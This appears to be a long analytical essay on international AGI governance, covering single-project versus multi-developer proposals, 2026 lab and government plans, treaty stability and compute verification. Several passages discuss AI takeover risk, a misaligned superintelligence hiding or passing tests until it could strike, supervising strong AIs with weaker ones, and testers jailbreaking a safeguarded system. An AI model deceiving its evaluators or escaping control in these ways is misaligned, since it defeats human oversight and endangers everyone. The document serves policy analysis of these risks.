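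The host government, presumably the United States, would regulate the companies. It could ban products, vet staff and stop work on stronger models until they met safety standards. Other governments would control how people used AI on their own territory.

Investors would need some assurance that Washington would not seize a successful company. Bostrom wants it to promise not to nationalise the companies, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreign investors to sell their shares. A company could make these promises more credible by holding some of its intellectual property abroad and building data centres in several countries. It might even give foreign governments cryptographic keys, so that its data centres would run only while enough of those governments kept sending their approval. Bostrom also counts on influential shareholders, who would have a reason to oppose a seizure. Unfortunately,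 they would have a similar reason to oppose a long halt to development, which could cost them a lot of money.

Bostrom argues that his model would be fairer than nationalisation, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans would score about 0.96 worldwide, while global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. That is a small improvement, and it may not extend to control. Suppose Class C holders owned 1% of a company and everyone else held Class A shares. The Class C holders would have

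1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 99) ≈ 91% of the votes.

The model allows for one company or several, and Bostrom doesn't choose between them. A single company could more easily pause or keep a harmful product off the market, while several would limit one another's power. He admits that China would probably continue its own projects either way, because the United States might refuse to sell it the best systems. The US government's brief ban on foreign access to Claude Mythos 5 suggests that even allies could not count on being able to buy them. But rivals who owned shares would have somewhat less reason to race or sabotage than they would if they faced a national project. The model also needs no treaty and little public money, so companies could begin at once.

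### More draws from the urn

Scher's main objection to having several developers uses an image that Bostrom had applied to inventions in general. Building an AGI is like drawing a ball from an urn in which some of the balls are misaligned systems, and more developers will draw more balls. If each draw has a chance *p* of producing a misaligned system, the chance of getting at least one in *n* independent draws is

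1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If *p* is 5%, Scher's example figure, the chance is 14% for three draws and 26% for six. He favors a single, tightly controlled process that would inspect each system carefully and use the aligned ones to improve the odds before drawing again.

The objection assumes that one bad system could do more harm than several good ones could prevent. Scher thinks so because people die easily, because an AI might gain control by threatening only a few of them, and because some technologies, such as engineered pandemics, seem to favour the attacker. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar argument about rival governments. It describes the result as "global Russian roulette" if each government accepts a high risk of losing control because it fears falling behind.

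The formula probably exaggerates the difference between one developer and several. A single project would also train one system after another, and each new generation would bring another chance of failure. The single project's advantage would be that one decision could stop it. Developers who use similar methods may also succeed or fail together, in which case an extra developer would add less risk than the formula implies.

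Hadshar replies that more developers also means more attempts at alignment. She worries more about a misaligned system with no equal than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. Davidson argues that even one responsible company could transform the situation. It might find and share a solution to alignment, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to AI that seeks power. It might also show that careful development can be profitable, which would leave other companies without an excuse for not doing the same. Scher estimates the chance that each achievement would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe at 75% for the alignment solution, 30% for the evidence about training and 20% for the proof of profitability. But he doubts that a company would give its competitors such valuable secrets.

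Davidson wrote that there was almost no evidence of AI seeking power by default, and predicted that strong evidence would make every developer work much harder to prevent it. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 partly tested this prediction. Despite OpenAI's pause and calls to slow down, the leading companies went on to release more capable models.

Davidson thinks one good company can outweigh a bad one now and for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. If he is right, the best number of developers may fall as AI improves, but by then companies will also be richer and harder to merge. In 2025, after becoming more worried about racing, he still thought two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six.

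### The chance of an AI takeover

The case against a single project looks weaker to people who think AI is likely to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. One reader objected in the online discussion that their whole argument depends on this low estimate, because it hardly matters which humans have too much power if an AI takes it from them.

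Whether a single project would do more good than harm depends heavily on how likely an AI takeover is. Suppose that the project would reduce the chance of a takeover by a quarter, and that a takeover and a permanent dictatorship would be equally bad. If the chance of a takeover is 8%, the project lowers it by 2 percentage points, so it does more harm than good if it adds more than 2 points to the chance of dictatorship. If the chance of a takeover is 40%, that threshold rises to 10 points. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that they have not modelled this trade-off.

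Hadshar answers that a single project might not reduce the chance of a takeover, since it could make the race with China worse. She adds that a human dictatorship would not obviously be better than an AI one. Her first point is stronger, but it applies to a national project, not to a worldwide one that includes China. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the US government can regulate a race between American companies but not a race with China. This makes the case for a joint US-China project stronger than the case for merging American companies. Hadshar's main doubt is that the two governments are very unlikely to agree to one.

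### One project for pre-training

Hadshar and Davidson also mention a compromise, which a commenter in the online discussion develops. In pre-training, usually the first and most expensive stage of building a model, the model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of data. Developers then adapt it to particular uses in post-training. Under the compromise, one project would do all the pre-training and test the resulting models for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would adapt the models, build products with them and compete for customers.

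The law would forbid the project to sell products, charge monopoly prices, lobby or try to influence public opinion. No Western rival would be racing it to pre-train a larger model, and the public would still benefit from competition. According to the comment, somebody would first have to work out whether the law could limit the project's power. That is a serious gap, because the project would have the strongest models before anyone else, and under the plan it could turn them into agents that do AI research.

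The division between the stages may not hold either. Scher noted that OpenAI had made its o1 model by applying reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, to an ordinary language model. He thought it about 65% likely that o1's much stronger successor, o3, was built on the same pre-trained model. If companies can make gains that large after pre-training, they could race one another in post-training, and the pre-training project could not stop them. The companies would also need either copies of the weights, which would increase the risk of theft, or access to the weights on the project's computers, which would make the companies dependent on the project.

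The opposite compromise would keep several developers but require each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. Scher thinks regulation this strict amounts to centralisation, because one authority decides who may train what and when. Davidson uses the word only for a single project that does all the pre-training, because he is mainly concerned that one organisation would have sole control of an extremely powerful technology. A regulator could stop every company's training runs without having a superintelligence of its own.

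## Limits and inspections without a joint project

States could create a regulator of this kind without building AGI together. Many people who want international control of AI favour some version of this, with agreed limits and inspectors but no joint laboratory. They disagree about how strict the limits should be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, wants to stop work on superintelligence, potentially for decades, while the leading AI companies want to carry on under limits that could slow them down.

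### A laboratory of alchemists

MIRI (September 2025) considered a world in which one project developed frontier AI under tight international controls and every country banned all other frontier development. It wrote that "by far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die." Eliminating competitors would not solve the problem of how to build a superintelligence safely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI compare an international project to build AI safely to an international team of alchemists in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that such a team can't turn lead into gold any more than a single alchemist can, and that even the plan all the alchemists think best will fail.

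The comparison with alchemy is a stronger argument against a project that goes ahead in ignorance than against one that waits. Under the MAGIC proposal, for example, the project would stop at existing capabilities until it could prove a stronger system safe. Later science did make the alchemists' goal possible, in a way. In 2025 physicists at CERN reported making about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold from lead in a particle accelerator. If a monopoly can wait for the science, as its supporters say, then ignorance is a reason for the project to wait, not a reason to reject it.

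MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* argues that even a well-funded crash programme could not correctly identify an adequate solution to alignment, so MIRI doubts that the project would know when to stop waiting for one. It expects a misaligned superintelligence to make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could strike decisively, which means the system might well pass the project's tests.

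Tests can mislead people even about much simpler problems. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes an AI system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours. They often got harmful answers, but nobody got them on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Developers can repair a safeguard after a failure like that, but MIRI fears a failure that would leave nobody to make repairs.

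Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the project's leaders would keep refusing. An official might see approving research as part of the job, or find it embarrassing to turn down bright scientists who promised a cure for cancer. The leaders might have to reject thousands of proposals over several decades without a single exception. If they wrongly approved one dangerous proposal in a thousand, the chance of at least one such mistake in 2,000 dangerous proposals would be

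1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

This error rate is invented, and many dangerous proposals would not end in catastrophe. But even very reliable officials would have trouble avoiding every mistake for that long.

As evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares cite two disasters from 1986. NASA had postponed the space shuttle Challenger's last launch three times in quick succession, and engineers at Chernobyl had tried their safety test in three earlier years without success. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people seem to tolerate no more than three delays. This pattern does not hold consistently, since NASA postponed the shuttle flight just before Challenger's at least five times. They acknowledge that they are less confident about institutions than about machine intelligence.

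The same worry applies to the ban that MIRI wants, because the governments enforcing it would hear the same promises of cures and wealth for just as long. A ban's one advantage is that nobody would have assembled the chips, the researchers and a director whose career depended on building the next system. A joint laboratory with a fixed ceiling on compute, as in Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, would keep some of this advantage, because its director could not approve a training run above the ceiling.

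The need for a joint project depends largely on where the missing science would come from. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal about alignment from current models. If he is right, extra time would be valuable, and researchers could use it without a joint laboratory. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would preserve access to current AI applications, so researchers could presumably keep studying them. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build smarter-than-human AI eventually, but they would first invest in making adult humans more intelligent. They add that people can support a shutdown without agreeing with them on this.

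### Inspectors before laboratories

Some campaigners for binding "red lines" on AI make the more practical objection that a "CERN for AI" is a distraction. The version governments are most likely to fund, a new public laboratory, would start well behind the companies and do little for safety. Merging the leading companies during a halt might do much more, but it has almost no political support. On this view, governments lack the will and the means to enforce limits, and more research would not fix that. They should therefore agree first on what no developer may do, and then create an inspectorate like the IAEA to check compliance.

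Negotiators could reach an agreement before settling every technical detail. The European Union passed its AI Act before officials had worked out all the thresholds. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer without requiring them to cut emissions. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later, and governments have tightened them since.

The nuclear precedent fits this order less well, because the IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main promise its inspectors now check. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that governments could start some inspections before they agree on limits. The ozone precedent has a different weakness, which Finke points out: ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, while AI progress is fast and exponential. An AI agreement that began with only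 a promise to cooperate might accomplish nothing before the danger arrived.

An inspectorate would concentrate less power than a joint laboratory, since it would never own a frontier system. It would also be cheaper and would not need scientists from rival states to share their most sensitive work. But it would not end the competition, and companies could race up to the limit. Unless the limit was permanent, someone would have to find out how to make stronger systems safe. The claim that enforcement matters more than research is therefore most convincing for the next few years, when the urgent task is to get any limit at all.

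### What the companies asked for in June and July

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI systems that might design their own successors. By May, its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. According to Fortune (2026), it supported a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) reported that the company also wanted the arrangement to be verifiable and planned to discuss it with policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other companies. The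 Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes this as a call for multilateral arms control, a stronger reading than Anthropic's words require.

Four days later, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) said there should "ultimately" be an international organisation to help coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals should be to let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The organisation would coordinate several efforts rather than run a single project, and much of the essay argues against concentrated power. Altman and Pachocki reject a future in which a few institutions control most of the capability. While asking for a way to slow development, they were also planning to speed up, and expected that AI might be doing a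 significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

Altman gave more detail in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. He proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and provide impartial analysis of AI systems' capabilities and dangers. Countries and companies that took part and followed the rules would get access to the technology. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he based the idea on the IAEA and the international rules for aviation safety and finance. He wanted the forum to act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and to protect them from commercial pressure to race.

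In MacAskill's plan, access is also the main reward for countries that give up frontier training, but some allies would get votes and equity as well. Access alone is a weaker inducement. Washington had cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models weeks before Altman's article, so other governments had reason to wonder how reliable access would be. SiliconANGLE also notes that outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre. Analysts at the Brookings Institution urged the G7 countries to accept the industry's offer to help set standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

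### Limits relative to people

OpenAI returned to the subject on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman call for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence becomes. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

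OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. At each step the model gives a probability *p* to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. Over *N* steps,

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N).

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so lower scores are better.

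Developers can stay under a cap on training compute and still build stronger systems by finding better algorithms. Measuring perplexity would reveal these gains when they make a model better at predicting text. But inspectors can estimate compute from chips and electricity, while to measure perplexity they would need access to the model and test text it had not already seen. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text. Nor does perplexity give a natural comparison with people, because language models are already far better than people at this task. Perplexity could be useful as one measure among several, but a treaty that relied on it alone could miss large gains in capability.

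Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and that every frontier laboratory should make the same commitment. Constantin reports that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Amodei published his own plan a few hours earlier. It would slow development with a "speed limit", but he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build it first, values its benefits, and believes that developers can make it safely. This view is in some tension with his company's request in June for the option of a temporary pause, though the company could want that option without wanting to use it. In his September essay, Amodei had proposed that democracies coordinate with one another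 and also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Democracies could do both at the same time.

### What governments have proposed

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also spoke on 30 November. Britain wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when it takes over the group's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have confidence that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards for discussion and offer its expertise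 to other countries.

The G20 includes the United States and China, so it is a better place than a US-led forum to negotiate a worldwide limit. But it has no inspectors or permanent staff, and its declarations are not binding. The compact would also need somebody with the authority to "step in", and Burnham has not proposed an international body for this.

The White House accord of September 2026 is narrower, because it consists of voluntary promises by six companies. Amodei says it advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has accepted. He also reports that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline sets no limits, but a later inspectorate could build on the evaluators and incident reports.

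| Proposal in 2026 | Who would take part | What it would add | Who could order a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Frontier laboratories in several countries | A verifiable way to slow or pause | Not settled |
| Altman and Pachocki, June | The leading AI efforts | An international organisation | The organisation would help the world to coordinate one |
| Altman, July | Countries and companies that accept the rules | Standards, analysis and access to AI | Not settled |
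| White House accord, September | Six American companies | Safety controls and audits | Nobody |
| OpenAI, November | Frontier laboratories | Shared limits on capability | Not settled |
| Manchester Compact, November | G20 countries | Four guardrails and proposed standards | Not settled |

None of these proposals would hand development to one project. The companies' support for limits is evidence that the industry would not uniformly oppose an agreement, but weak evidence that they would accept a particular limit. They made the June requests while preparing to sell shares to the public, as Semafor pointed out, and a binding halt could be expensive for their new shareholders.

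### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has worked out a much more complete scheme. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes Plan A, a course of action the group recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would have arrived in 2030 without government action. The group recommends a deal between all the major powers, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

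Under Plan A, the United States and China would limit and inspect AI development without building AI jointly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes how the two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and move nearly all existing ones to licensed data centres that each side could audit. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba would continue to train their own models there. The two governments would set a shared ceiling on capability and raise it for both countries at the same time. A body called the Consortium would steer progress but would not train models itself.

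Buteau observes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that a single project tries to get far ahead of everyone else, whereas Plan A would let many companies and countries catch up near the frontier. Plan A may still count as centralisation, depending on the definition. Aaron Scher would probably say that it does, and Tom Davidson would probably say that it does not.

Under Plan A, the two countries would stop in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the most brilliant humans. They would keep these systems in guarded data centres, have other AIs and people watch them, and use them to work on alignment. MIRI disagrees sharply with this part and, in its briefing, calls plans to align superintelligence using weaker AIs unsound. If MIRI is right, the extra years under Plan A would go to research that nobody could trust. If weaker systems can do useful work under guard, as Astral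 Codex Ten expects, a ban that halted development well before reaching them would give up the best available help.

Plan A also differs from MIRI's treaty on how long a limit can last. Astral Codex Ten argues that arms control agreements tend to break down, so the countries should aim to finish within a decade or two. The AI Futures Project expects the two governments to locate about 98.5% of existing chips, and estimates that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

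Falling compute requirements would add to the pressure. If the compute needed for training kept falling at the rate that Ho and colleagues cite, a system that took 10^26 FLOP to train at the start would take 10^21 after ten years, which a single H100 chip could do in about a month. The trend may not last, and governments could slow it by restricting research on algorithms. But according to Astral Codex Ten, stopping the trend altogether might require authoritarian measures.

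Plan A only postpones the question of who should hold the greatest power. Around 2040, governments would give AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, once researchers were very certain that the AIs were aligned. People would continue to make ordinary policy. Many people who object to a single project because it concentrates power would presumably object to this too.

### A global project as the way out of a halt

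Any agreement short of a permanent ban has to settle when developers may continue. Finke studied this question in July 2026, assuming that NATO's members and China had capped the compute used to train AI and that a country that broke its promise would mainly damage its reputation. Finke examined treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, climate and ozone. None of them sets out specific conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. Most of their rules about ending are for states that want to leave early.

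MIRI's draft treaty appears to include the creation of a global AI project as one possible condition. Finke quotes the draft as requiring, among other things, a globally monitored project "that proceeds with due caution". The draft also refers to an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. MIRI's researchers could therefore accept a joint laboratory once the science of alignment existed, but they oppose using one to get through the period before then.

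Finke rates each condition on four criteria, with accuracy the most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks whether the danger has fallen.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Preserves sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in safety research and society's preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
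| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |

The global project does rather badly. It rates no better than an absence of incidents on any criterion, and worse on sovereignty. Its accuracy is only medium because creating a project does not in itself make AI safer, and its managers would still have to decide when to hold back and when to continue. States might never create it, because it would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation and might become more powerful than some of its members. If the treaty required a particular country to join, that country could keep the cap in force by staying out.

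The high rating for verifiability seems generous. Everyone could see whether a global project existed, but they might argue for years about whether it was proceeding cautiously enough.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement instead. During that time, a new organisation would draw up conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then have to approve those conditions. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw on four months' notice. This period is based partly on how long the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to complete.

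This puts the restrictions first and leaves the hardest technical question until later, much as the campaigners for red lines suggest. The plan is weakest if the parties disagree after five years. They may agree to extend the cap for two more years or end it. If an extension needs everyone's consent, a country that wants to resume training can reject the proposed conditions, refuse the extension and wait for the cap to expire. Finke suggests a chosen group of signatories could approve the next phase if unanimity looked too unlikely. The treaty could also keep the cap in place until the parties agreed to lift it, though fewer countries might then be willing to sign.

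## Would members keep to the deal?

No higher authority can force states to keep their promises, whether they agree to build AGI together or only to cap its development. Pollution treaties have the same weakness. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, called the lack of an enforcer their essential feature and modelled when countries would comply out of self-interest alone.

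### Two conditions for stability

A single project is stable if no member gains by leaving or cheating, and no outsider gains by staying out and building a rival. Suppose that *n* countries belong to the project, that each member receives M(n), and that each outsider who respects the ban receives O(n). No member gains by leaving if

M(n) ≥ O(n − 1),

because a country that leaves becomes an outsider to a group with one member fewer. If the country would leave in order to build its own AGI, the comparison is with what it could expect from doing that. The same comparison applies to outsiders: O(n) has to be at least as large as the expected payoff from a rival project.

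Economists usually define the second condition differently, asking whether any outsider would gain by joining, because they want to predict how large a treaty will grow. A country that stays out of a pollution treaty weakens it a little, but an AGI treaty could become worthless if a country outside it built the first superintelligence.

In Barrett's models, a treaty that many countries would keep usually achieves little. When cooperation would bring large benefits, each country also has more to gain by leaving it to the others. An AGI agreement would be easier to start, because the United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute and neither could expect the other to hold back alone.

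### Why superintelligence might be a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that both powers should prefer restraint. They start by assuming, as supporters of a race usually do, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

On these assumptions, they argue, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system that could defeat every army would be disastrous if it escaped control, and it would probably become that powerful too quickly for researchers to develop ways of controlling it. Even if they managed to, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. A government that trusted its rival to hold back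 would therefore hold back too, which makes the situation a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. (The payoff table in the paper seems to contain a slip. It favours a side that holds back while the other races, which would make restraint the best choice in every case.)

Whether Katzke and Futerman are right depends on how likely a race is to end in catastrophe. Some illustrative payoffs show why. Let joint restraint be worth 10 to each side, winning alone 14, surviving a two-sided race 5, and losing to a sole racer 0. A catastrophe costs both sides 100, whoever causes it. A side that races alone, with a chance *p* of catastrophe, can expect

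14(1 − p) − 100p = 14 − 114p.

If both sides race, they have less time for safety work, so let the chance of catastrophe be two percentage points higher.

| Expected payoff to one side | Racing alone carries a 2% risk | Racing alone carries a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| It races alone | 11.7 | 2.6 |
| It holds back and the other races | −2 | −10 |
| Both race | 0.8 | −7.6 |

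At a 2% risk, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 10%, each side does best to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. The change happens where 14 − 114p = 10, at a risk of about 3.5%. Holding back is the best response to a racing rival only if the risk is above 58%.

The example supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification can be far from perfect. The more both sides fear a race, the less proof each needs that the other will hold back. If the risk is 4%, a side should hold back only if it is at least 83% sure that the other will. At 5% it needs to be 61% sure, and at 10% only 24%.

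Suppose one government puts the risk at 10% and the other puts it at 2%. The second will race regardless, and the first, if it realises this, will race too. So a deal is stable without outside pressure only if both governments believe the danger is serious and each knows that the other believes it. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are well informed, and say they do not argue for this. They also describe how a frightened government might still race if it thinks its own superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control, but that waiting carries a 20% chance of China building one, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own.

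### Seizure by the host state

The host government would be the member best placed to cheat, because the computers and many of the staff would be on its territory. Fear of catastrophe would also deter it less from seizing the project than from racing, because a host that took over a finished system would not have to rush its development. It might get most of the benefit of winning alone without adding much to the risk of an accident, but it would still risk war or a new race with the members it had expelled.

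A host may be able to cut off its partners without seizing anything. In the 1970s Iran acquired an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France, and lent $1 billion towards it. After the revolution of 1979 the two governments quarrelled for more than a decade, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. France was not solely to blame, because Iran's new government had at first tried to get out of the contract. But the dispute shows that a minority share is worth little when another country has the plant. In June 2026 the US government ordered that foreign users of Claude Mythos 5 be cut off, which suggests that a host could withhold AI just as easily, and much faster.

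A small neutral host such as Singapore, which the MAGIC proposal suggests, would struggle to keep what it seized, but would also struggle to defend the site against a great power. In 1946, American planners proposed spreading nuclear plants among several countries so that no one country would get them all if international control collapsed. An AGI project could do the same with its data centres, but each site would probably need a copy of the weights to be useful, so a collapse could leave several hostile states with the same powerful system.

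MacAskill's plan to divide the decryption key would protect stored copies of the weights better than it would protect a running system. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that attackers might be able to extract weights by measuring the physical signals that chips give off, and that this would be much easier for the organisation operating the chips than for an outsider.

Shared kill switches would be more useful in a sudden seizure, unless the host had already disconnected them. But they would disable chips, not copies of the weights. According to Barnett, a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. A host that had copied the weights could therefore use the system on a small scale almost at once, although it would need far more chips to train a successor or serve a whole economy. The switches would probably gain the other members some months, but any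 holder could also shut down the project by mistake or threaten to shut it down.

### Leaks of weights and ideas

Barnett reports that the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a fast office internet connection could send it in a little over two hours. Normal training also leaves many copies on different chips, and nobody has found a way to prove to another country that every copy is gone. If a member left the consortium, or the members dissolved it, each would have reason to suspect the others of keeping a copy.

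Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that governments should prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model, because containing one afterwards may be prohibitively difficult. This argument applies to a consortium that intends to build AGI as well as to its rivals. Under a moratorium with no joint project, thieves and departing members would have much less to take.

The scientists' knowledge would also be a risk. A consortium would teach its methods to researchers from many countries, and some of them would go home. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development. Inspectors could regularly interview the most important ones, much as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview staff at the sites they visit. Interviews would be less useful once AI systems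 did most of the research, because those systems are easy to copy and hard to find.

Officials may also misjudge which ideas are sensitive. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the atomic bomb worked and how the Manhattan Project had developed it. General Groves supported publication, partly to show scientists what they could safely say in public, and thought the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies.

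Perfect secrecy might not make the project safe either. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival may keep up with a project by stealing its research, and may decide to attack the project if it can't steal the research.

### Finding a secret project

Katzke and Futerman expect satellites to detect the data centres that a superintelligence project would need. They add that arms control works best when inspectors can distinguish a technology's military use from its civilian uses, and when the technology is not deeply embedded in the economy. Inspectors can then check compliance without learning many other secrets. They accept that AI in general meets neither condition, but think superintelligence would meet both because nobody would yet depend on it.

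This seems too optimistic. Companies have worked toward AGI by building and selling a series of models, and training a forbidden system might look much like training a permitted one. The clearest difference would be the amount of compute, so inspectors would need to know where the chips were.

New chips are easier to trace than chips already in use, because one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced chips (United Nations, 2025). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. At roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, 660,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the threshold in MacAskill's treaty, in about six weeks. The smuggled chips presumably went to many buyers and would be hard to bring together,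 but a tenth of them could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time.

Inspectors would have several ways to look for hidden sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests infrared satellite images, records from companies that supply data centres, and visits to suspicious places. It also says a large AI company could be suspicious if it claimed to spend a billion dollars' worth of compute on weather simulations. Data centres that were underwater or otherwise well hidden would be hard to find with these methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that purchases for a covert project might leave a substantial money trail.

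Scher lists 28 measures, including search warrants, sting operations and rewards for whistleblowers. Some of the measures are not yet ready to use. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and some received 30% of the penalties they helped to collect. A scientist who exposed a government's secret AI project would probably also need asylum for their whole family.

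A secret project with tens of thousands of chips and hundreds of researchers would probably be discovered eventually, but nobody can say how soon, because no such inspection regime exists. Military sites would be the hardest to check. Even a government that was keeping the deal might refuse to open them, since inspectors could learn other secrets there. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention gave one another the right to demand an inspection of any facility at short notice, and none has ever used it. Barnett points to a more hopeful precedent, the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust.

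### When less compute is enough

Even a good search would become less useful as developers learned to train equally capable systems with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found that the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. Barnett cites estimates of 3 to 60 for this yearly factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a median of about 10, with a range from 2 to 400, but calls its method quite unreliable.

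A hundredfold reduction would bring the largest training runs of 2025 from about 10^26 FLOP down to MAGIC's cap of 10^24. Estimates of how long this would take vary greatly.

| Source | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 2.6 to 6.6 years |
| Barnett | 3 to 60 times | 1.1 to 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 10 times (range 2 to 400) | 2 years (range 9 months to 6.6 years) |

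These rates come from a period when companies were free to do research. Scher guesses informally that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If that slowed the yearly reduction from tenfold to twofold, the cap would last almost seven years instead of two. But some of the research would be almost impossible to stop, because it can be done on clusters so small that nobody knows how to find them all. Scher cites a finding that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s, or the equivalent, for about half of the innovations behind two leading models.

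A small secret laboratory might still struggle to turn such ideas into a dangerous system. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which are worth using. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also suggests that most of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. Developers replaced an older kind of neural network with the transformer and found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If later progress is similar, a covert project with few chips would benefit less from it than the averages imply.

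Better methods for distributed training would also let cheats combine many small clusters that were each under the legal limit. Barnett suggests restricting the memory of unmonitored clusters or having internet companies look for unusual flows of data. Governments could lower the limits too, but would then have to inspect many more sites.

A consortium would contribute to this problem itself, because it would need more efficient methods to make progress, and every such method that leaked would make its monopoly harder to enforce. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Researchers cannot take back a discovery once others have learned it, so a leak is harder to undo than a government's refusal to allow inspections.

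### Rewards, sanctions and sabotage

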